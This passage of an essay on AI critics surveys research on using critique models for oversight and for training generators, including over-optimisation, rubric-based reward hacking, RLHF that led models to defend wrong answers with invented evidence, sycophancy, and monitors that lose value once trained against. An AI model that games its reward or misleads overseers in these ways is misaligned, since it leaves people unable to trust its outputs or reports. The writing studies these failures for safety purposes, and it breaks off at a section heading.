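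Generators can also improve on a second attempt without help from a critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes a test of this on writing tasks. Revising without a critique raised the average score by 1.0 point, as did revising with generic advice. Revising with a critique of a different text raised it by 0.6 points, and revising with a trained critic's critique of the actual text raised it by 2.8. Most of the 2.8-point gain therefore came from advice specific to the text.

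The researchers then trained the generator to favour its own revisions over the original texts, using pairs in which a judge model preferred the revision. This raised the score of its first drafts, written without a critic, from 72.3 to 76.0. After three rounds of alternating between training the critic and training the generator, the score reached 76.7.

A critic worked best with the generator it had been trained to help. It raised that generator's score by 3.6 points, while critics trained to help two smaller models raised it by 2.3 and 2.8 points. A judge model gave higher ratings to critiques from larger untrained critics, but those critiques brought little extra improvement on average. A good critique for one model isn't necessarily the best one for another, and the same may be true for people.

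*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method as scalable oversight. A weaker model critiques a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. They then train the stronger model to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it. Its average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on a test of following instructions, and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions. Both gains use the best results at any point in training, and the science score had dropped back to 39.3% by the end.

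The method is meant for tasks that the weaker model can't judge, but the researchers can decide which critiques to keep only if they know whether the revised answer is correct. The experiment also measures only how much the stronger model improves. The weaker model stays the same during training, so the gap in ability between them widens.

It isn't clear how much the critiques contributed to the gains on instructions. In an earlier test without training, Jin and colleagues gave the stronger model 16 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. The researchers then reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and the model still solved 88.0%, so most of the gain may have come from the chance to revise. But on science questions, the bad critiques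 eliminated the gain entirely.

### Writing a critique before giving a score

Developers can also use critiques to make a reward model more accurate. A standard reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a single score r. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. The model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y⁺ is

$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

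Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose have a high predicted probability of being preferred. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, that probability is 73%.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had the reward model write a critique before giving its score. In their method, Critic-RM, a language model first writes several critiques of each answer and gives a provisional score with each. The researchers keep the critiques whose scores agree with people's preferences, and refine them by ranking or summarising them. The model then learns to write critiques like these, and training gradually shifts towards predicting people's preferences from both the answer and the critique. The method doesn't need a stronger model to supply the critiques.

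Critic-RM was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language models used as judges. Its critiques also helped correct faulty reasoning, which raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 2.5–3.2%.

Training requires only a score, but writing an explanation first can make the score more accurate, which weakens the argument that explanations mainly benefit the overseer. A judge that is more accurate on preference tests doesn't necessarily train a better generator. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge rewarded for its reasons trained a better generator than the judge rewarded only for its verdicts.

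The form of the explanation can also affect how accurate the critic is. *Verify Less, Evolve More* compares critics that had to assess each idea against a fixed list of criteria with critics that could reason freely. After learning from examples, both types correctly predicted about 55% of outcomes as "improve", "tie" or "lose". After reinforcement learning, the critics with a list reached 60.7%, while the others fell to 40.3% as they began to write shorter analyses and rely on superficial shortcuts. In this case, a developer who only wanted accurate scores had a reason to ask for structured explanations.

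### Training on the critic's verdict

The most direct route from critic to generator is to let the critic determine the reward. One difficulty is that a long answer can be wrong in many places, and checking everything is expensive. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a passes check c, and 0 if it fails. The answer is entirely correct when

$$\min_c R(a,c) = 1$$

A single failed check brings the minimum down to 0, so a critic that can find that check makes the others unnecessary.

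*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to look for a check that the generator's output will fail. When the generator writes a biography of Michael Jackson, for example, the critic picks one statement that is likely to be false, and an outside tool checks it against Wikipedia. If the statement is false, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator earns 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. The researchers train both models on the results, so the critic has to look for new kinds of error as the generator improves.

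For eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter generator, RLAC reduced the average number of false statements from 12.0 to 3.0 and slightly increased the number of true ones. An existing method that checks every statement left 3.8 false statements and used about 439,000 checks during training, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The safety case for critics relies on a similar saving, since an overseer who only has to confirm one flaw can skip most of the search, but RLAC used the saving to train the generator.

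*Verify Less, Evolve More* also describes a critic that replaces only some of the tests. The critic gives 16 verdicts on each idea. If at most three disagree with the majority, the majority verdict sets the reward. Otherwise, the researchers run a test. 36.3% of ideas needed a test, so with a budget of 10,000 tests, the researchers could train the model that proposes ideas for about 110 steps instead of 40. Its average score was 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every reward came from a test. The larger critic gave a similar gain when the researchers used it to train a larger model to propose ideas.

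This comparison overstates the saving because the budget leaves out the roughly 26,500 test results that the researchers used to train each critic. A developer training only one generator might do better to use those tests to train the generator directly. Training a critic makes more sense if it can be reused across many training runs.

The experiments differ in how much they rely on evidence from outside the critic:

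| Source | Task | Score before | Score after | Generator retrained? | What the critic's training relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critique-RL* | Mathematics | 36.9% | 48.6% | No | Known answers |
| Jin and colleagues | Following instructions | 61.6% | 68.7% | Yes | Example responses, with a correctness check on revised answers |
| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | Writing | 72.3 | 76.7 | Yes | Ratings by a larger language model |
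| Wu and colleagues | Factual biographies | 65.3% | 88.9% | Yes | Wikipedia |
| *Verify Less, Evolve More* | Machine-learning ideas | 18.8 | 25.2 | Yes | Results of real tests |

The scores are on different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. In four of the five cases, the researchers could check at least some results against known answers, facts or tests. The critic extended a limited number of reliable checks to more answers, or made better use of each check. These results support the premise that a critic can be a reward signal, but they are weaker evidence for tasks that nobody can reliably check.

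The writing experiment comes closest to such a task, because its reward came from another model's judgment. A generator could have learned to increase its reward without writing better. Three people therefore compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which generator had written them. The majority preferred the text from the generator trained with the critic in 42 cases and the original generator's text in three. So people could see the improvement, although they can judge most writing without a critic's help.

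### DeepSeekMath-V2, step by step

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, combines selection, revision and reinforcement learning. Earlier mathematics models learned mainly from whether their final answers were correct. That reward misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it can't be used for problems that only ask for a proof. Shao and colleagues' verifier instead scores the written proof, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one that is fundamentally flawed.

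**Training the verifier.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

It therefore earned half the reward for giving 0.5 to a fundamentally flawed proof.

To stop the verifier from inventing flaws, the researchers had experts rate some of its analyses and trained a second verifier to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating, so a correct score with a made-up justification could earn nothing.

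**Training the proof writer.** The researchers took a copy of the already trained verifier and trained it to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as the reward. In later rounds, the verifier started from a model that could both write and verify proofs.

At first the proof writer was a poor judge of its own work. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore also rewarded honest self-assessment. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s, the proof writer gives itself s′, and the written self-assessment earns a rating of m, the total reward for a correctly formatted response is

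$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table shows the rewards when m is 1. This overstates the rewards for the false claims, because a self-assessment that overlooks flaws should get a lower rating.

| Proof's score from the verifier | Proof writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model always gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and even more for fixing it. Its best strategy is to look for mistakes and fix as many as possible before finishing.

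**Repeating the loop.** As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. At first, experts labelled new proofs with the help of several AI-written analyses of each one. Shao and colleagues realised that the experts were now mostly checking flaws the AI had already pointed out. The second verifier had learned to do this checking, which was easier than finding flaws from scratch.

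They then automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the second verifier votes several times on whether the flaws reported in each analysis are real. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score pass this check. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

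The argument for critics is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, so a person can stay in charge of a stronger system. DeepSeek relied on the same difference to continue training without a person labelling each new proof.

Analysing a proof many times also helps support the harder claim that it has no flaws. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 64 analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But the analyses aren't independent, because they come from the same model. If the model doesn't understand why a step is wrong, all 64 may miss the error.

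For the hardest competition problems, the researchers used the final model both to write proofs and to check them. They started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 written checks of each proof. In each round, they kept the best-scoring proofs and had the model revise them in response to some of the checks. They stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

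The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were good enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America. The best human score was 90.

These results show that a critic of written arguments can be part of a highly capable system. They don't show how much of the performance came from training on the critic's verdicts, because the model also used a lot of computing power to select and revise proofs. On a separate set of 91 problems, it outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without repeated revision. The experts' grades are better evidence than this comparison, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and the model had been trained to score well with that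 verifier.

The same training could also help an overseer. When the model didn't fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. That is much more useful to a reader than a confident claim that the proof is correct, although Shao and colleagues didn't measure how much it helped people judge the proofs.

### Machine-checked proofs as the limiting case

A proof checker such as Lean is nearly a perfect verifier. It meets most of Wei's conditions very well because its verdicts are objective and its checks are automatic. The main exception is continuous reward, since the checker rejects a proof with one small error just as it rejects nonsense. A critic of written proofs can give partial credit, which may help a generator that rarely succeeds.

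Perhaps because of these advantages, the fallible critic has been competitive with the near-perfect checker. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of their rewards, but it shows that strong results don't require a perfect verifier.

Formal checking is now common in AI mathematics. According to a November 2026 post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October came with proof code that a computer could check. Any checker that can confirm these proofs for readers can also score a model's attempts during training without being modified. The 45% figure doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, however.

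The overseer also gains a great deal, since they can accept a proof without following it once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. A near-perfect checker therefore supports the premise that a good verifier is a reward signal, but it doesn't show that the generator gains as much as the overseer.

### Evidence that developers use critics this way

Companies have done much of this research. DeepSeek built its verifier to train a proof writer. Meta employees worked on *Verify Less, Evolve More* and on Yu and colleagues' Critic-RM, and ByteDance employees worked on *Critique-RL*. These published experiments show that the companies are interested in using critics to improve generators, but not that they use the methods in their products. OpenAI's engineers have described separate requirements for verifiers used in training and for the code reviewer its customers see.

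Evidence about unpublished methods is weaker. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* reported that OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that rated answers automatically, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reported that OpenAI had used the verifier in the model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

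The Decoder was summarising reporting by The Information, a technology news site. The original article appears to be *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, which draws on unnamed people involved in OpenAI's work. The Information also published an article specifically about universal verifiers, listed as a source for Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 161*.

These are press reports, so they can't establish how the verifier works or how much it contributed to the Olympiad result. If they are accurate, OpenAI was using AI verdicts as a reward well beyond tasks with an answer key, whether or not it needed safety researchers' work on critics to do so. But a verifier that only rates answers is a discriminator, and OpenAI could train on its ratings even if the verifier never produced an explanation a person could check.

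## What training against a critic does to its value for oversight

When a developer uses a critic to improve a generator, selection and training remove mistakes that the critic can detect. If an overseer then uses the same critic to check the generator's answers, the critic will miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

### Using one critic twice

In this example with invented numbers, a generator is right 60% of the time. A critic passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. If the overseer uses the critic only as a check, the critic catches 80% of the errors. Since 40% of the answers are wrong, 8% of all answers are wrong but passed.

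Now suppose the developer has the generator write two answers to each question and keeps the one the critic passes. If the critic passes both or neither, the developer picks one at random.

- In 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs both answers are right, so the developer keeps a right one.
- In 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs both are wrong, so the developer keeps a wrong one.
- In the remaining 48%, one is right and one is wrong. The critic passes only the wrong answer with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It gives both answers the same verdict with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the random choice then picks the wrong one half the time. The developer therefore keeps the wrong answer in 0.02 + 0.13 = 15% of these pairs.

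The error rate falls from 40% to

$$0.16 + 0.48 \times 0.15 = 0.232$$

The overseer then runs the same critic on the answer the developer kept. When both answers in a pair are wrong, the critic passes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. When only one is wrong, the developer keeps it and the critic passes it with probability 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.11. The share of all outputs that are wrong but passed is

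$$0.16 \times 0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.11 = 0.1104$$

The critic now catches the other 12.2 points of the 23.2% that are wrong, or 52% of the errors instead of 80%.

If the overseer instead uses a second critic with the same pass rates but independent errors, that critic still catches 80% of the errors, because it wasn't used to choose the answer. This leaves 0.232 × 0.2 = 4.6% of outputs wrong but passed. A held-out critic is one that the developer uses only to check a generator, never to train the generator or select its answers.

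The difference grows as the developer selects from more answers.

| Answers per question | Wrong after selection | Errors the same critic catches | Wrong but passed by the same critic | Wrong but passed by a held-out critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 80% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 52% | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 12% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 12.9% | under 1% | 12.9% | 2.6% |

The critic still judges each answer as well as it did before. In every row, 12.9% of the answers it passes are wrong. But it passes 62% of single answers and 86% of answers selected from pairs, so selection gives users more answers that pass the check without making a passed answer more reliable. With the held-out critic, only 6.3% of the passed answers from pairs are wrong.

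### When the score rises and quality falls

In the example, more selection never makes the answers worse, because every wrong answer is equally likely to fool the critic. With a real critic, strong enough selection or training can cause over-optimisation, in which the critic's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these to select or train a generator's answers. True quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection it followed

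$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would normally write. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the flaws in the score erode that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it held up when they tried 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

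Larger reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results. A larger generator gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at about the same distance, with about the same gap between the score and true quality. This is weak evidence that stronger generators won't always exploit a given reward model more, since Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes. They also point out that simple random noise in the score would slow the improvement without reversing it, so something more than noise must cause the decline.

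*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated this work with a formula that includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The formula closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judge.

Developers now often replace the learned reward model with a language model judge that marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also had the judge explain each mark, which made it a simple critic. They trained a generator on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one,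 GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, then re-marked the answers.

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's marks improved much less and then levelled off. The share of criteria newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Better critics therefore make better reward signals, and over-optimisation isn't inevitable within a training run of ordinary length.

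However, even a good judge can reward the wrong things if it correctly applies a bad rubric. The three panel models preferred the medical answers from the generator trained with the stronger judge on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78% when they compared answers without them. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A held-out critic that used the same rubrics would have missed the decline, so an overseer also needs to vary what the critic looks for.

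The training judge's scores may keep rising after the answers start getting worse. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Scale Labs presented in September 2026, trained generators with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. GPT-4o-mini often marked criteria as met when Claude did not, and rarely the reverse. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

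To make such shortcuts less rewarding, Yang and colleagues removed a random selection of criteria from the rubric at each training step. They removed the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores remained comparable. A heading that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score when that criterion is removed, while a generally better answer still scores well. The table shows the results for the largest generator, which has 8 billion parameters.

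| Questions | Criteria removed at each step | Best score from Claude | Average score from Claude late in training | Reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 98.0% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 97.6% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 94.8% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 95.7% |

Rubric dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Dropout works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, two near-duplicates are both removed only 25% of the time, so the generator can usually still earn the reward. Removing similar criteria as a group improved Claude's scores further.

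Claude is also an imperfect judge of quality, but Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would make its scores too high or too low throughout, not make them fall while the other judge's rose. They also found that the decline was concentrated in criteria that call for substance, such as comparing findings or explaining limitations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more controlled setup, giving the judge known biases to study how each one leads to reward hacking.

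A developer watching only the reward in the last column of the table would have had no reason to stop training. The held-out judge showed when to stop, but if a developer repeatedly picks the version of a generator that this judge rates highest, the judge loses some of its value as an independent check. As a partial alternative, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the generator's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when it could see the rubric. This measure needed no outside judge, and in every run it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether a particular answer is right.

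### Approval without correctness

Human judgment can also be a flawed measure of correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved more of the models' outputs after training than before, although correctness barely improved.

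| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval | People's error rate before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions | Model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

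*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general preference model. Wen and colleagues reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF.

Later work questioned whether the training was typical. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded. The generator couldn't learn to answer correctly with this setup.

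Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, but restored the stories, switched to a newer generator and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of correctness. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long document either.

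The experiment is therefore weak evidence about typical RLHF. It is more relevant when whoever supplies the reward can't check the facts, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. A critic that only assesses how an argument reads would have the same weakness as that reward model, but one that quotes the relevant passage could help correct it.

Other evidence suggests that answers can win more approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a product-description test, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading but literally true statements more common. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the model encouraged a user who reported feeling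 like both a god and a prophet.

More generally, training a model against a monitor can leave the monitor blind to what it was meant to detect.

### Training that made answers easier to check

Training against a checker can also help an overseer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI first trained a model only to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

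The researchers then tried a game between a large generator, the prover, and a much smaller discriminator, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned a high reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scored highly.

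The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the next verifier, which learned to reject them. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover had to write solutions that even a small model could tell apart from the sneaky ones.

People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge over the rounds of training. By the end, people judged these solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The human judges weren't involved in the training, so the prover couldn't have learned their weaknesses. Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, but this result comes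 from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method worked under fairly narrow conditions. The researchers knew every correct answer and used these answers both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. When they rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, the verifier still became somewhat harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgements. The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well with verifiers that used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

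The clearer solutions were correct less often, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy in the original result at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. When they ran a similar game with smaller, publicly available models, the gap was larger, with accuracy of 22.3% compared with 57.0%.

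Kim and Lee then divided the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct and a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, right or wrong, and it did so 99.8% of the time. The system was 56.9% accurate, almost the same as the solver alone. The translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately, so their experiment replicates the loss of accuracy but not the benefit to people.

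Training on a checker's verdicts doesn't always help the generator as much as the overseer. In the original game, the generator became less accurate and its work became easier for people to judge than with training for correctness alone. This is limited evidence about critics, because the verifier gave only scores and the task was simple math with known answers.

### How independent a second critic can be

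The held-out critic in the worked example performed well because its errors were independent of the first critic's. Real models often learn from similar data, and their mistakes overlap. As with the NeurIPS committees, some agreement is due to chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their results will still match on 82% of questions. A standard measure of similarity allows for this:

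$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is how often the models' results match and c_exp is how often they would match by chance. If these two models matched on 91% of questions, k would be 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B,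 at 51% against 41%.

Choosing a critic from another company helps only partly. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which included 349 models on one leaderboard, found that models chose the same wrong answer more often when they shared a developer or a basic design, and also when they were more accurate. An overseer who picks the two best available models as generator and critic may therefore get a pair with unusually similar blind spots.

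Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including those from different companies.

If 0.21 also applied to the critics in the worked example, the held-out critic would leave 6.0% of outputs wrong but passed, instead of 4.6%, which is still much lower than the 11.0% from using one critic twice. The overlap matters more when the developer selects more heavily, because the first critic missed nearly all the remaining errors. With eight answers per question, the held-out critic would catch 63% of the errors instead of 80%, leaving 4.8% of outputs wrong but passed instead of 2.6%.

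These figures assume that the correlation stays fixed during training, but it might change, since a generator that learns to exploit one critic may be learning to exploit weaknesses that others share. The two training judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared made very different numbers of mistakes, but the mistakes fell into the same categories in almost the same proportions. The judges gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted text that was only on the right topic. Both judges came from OpenAI, so a critic from another developer might have shown a different pattern.

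Some of the apparent overlap in errors may also come from the task instead of the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated marking conventions or the judges all reading criteria more literally than people do. The data couldn't separate these explanations. If the criteria are at fault, rewriting them could help more than finding a less similar model.

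Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. A company that finds a critic that is independent enough then has to keep it out of training, which is partly an institutional problem.

Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from the weaker model's, partly because the weaker model's labels contained information that the stronger one lacked. If the same is true of critics, the ones that would make the best independent checks would also improve the generator the most in training, so it may be tempting to use them for that.

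## Whether developers would build the same critics anyway

A company that wants a stronger generator has a reason to build critics whether or not safety researchers help. If it would soon have built the same critic anyway, the researchers' work changes little, for better or worse. In the invented example of the 400-line generator, the critic narrowed or widened the gap between generator and overseer depending on what the company would have done without it.

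The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, emphasizing the relative timing of technologies that affect each other's risks.

Timing matters for critics too, because safety researchers who build one mostly change *when* it arrives. Suppose that a critic gives overseers a gain of g_O and generators a gain of g_G, and that without the researchers these gains would have come later by d_O and d_G months. If a month of each point of gain counts equally, the work favours oversight when

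$$g_O d_O > g_G d_G$$

Suppose a safety team publishes a method that lets overseers catch 10 more flaws in every hundred and, when used in training, makes a generator 20 points more accurate. Without the team, developers would have found the training use six months later, because it makes money, and the oversight use two years later. Multiplying each gain by the number of months it arrived early gives 10 × 24 = 240 point-months for oversight and 20 × 6 = 120 for capabilities. If developers would have found both uses six months later, the figures would be 60 and 120, and the method would have helped capabilities more. These numbers are invented, and a point of oversight may not be worth the same as a point of accuracy.

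Safety researchers sometimes excuse a critic's effect on capabilities with the replaceability argument, the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway. But if developers would have built an identical critic at the same time, the researchers' work didn't speed up capabilities or help oversight. The argument favours building critics only if developers would be slower to use them to help overseers than to train generators.

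In coding, both delays are probably short. Companies already train generators on critics' verdicts, and customers who can't keep up with AI-written code want AI reviewers. Critics that help people judge research plans have a less obvious market.

### RLHF as a precedent

People have already had this debate about RLHF. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike treats RLHF as alignment research and also reports how much it improved the product. Training OpenAI's InstructGPT on human feedback took about 50,000 human comparisons and raised people's preference for its answers as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have.

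Paul Christiano has argued that developing RLHF did little to speed up AI overall, and *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes his reasons. Imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and other techniques could fix many obvious problems. RLHF was becoming more important, but it was also becoming more certain that somebody would have developed it. Christiano generally expected capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress.

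*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies by comparing AI research to a market. It argues that both become efficient only when competition is heavy and people with the relevant information work to make them efficient. A valuable idea in machine learning can therefore go unused for some time.

Leike's recollections give this reply some support. He had thought it reasonably likely that RLHF wouldn't work. Training was unreliable, a colleague's intuitions about tuning were important to the early Atari results, and the team needed many attempts. If the people developing RLHF doubted it, their competitors might well have taken years to try it. We can't tell from this how many years, and Christiano could still be right that the delay had little effect on overall progress.

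Critics are probably easier to replace now than RLHF was then. Several companies have published ways of using critics to train generators, so developers no longer need to be persuaded that the idea works. A safety team that improves these methods today is more likely to be months than years ahead of the companies.

### A dispute about supervising harder tasks

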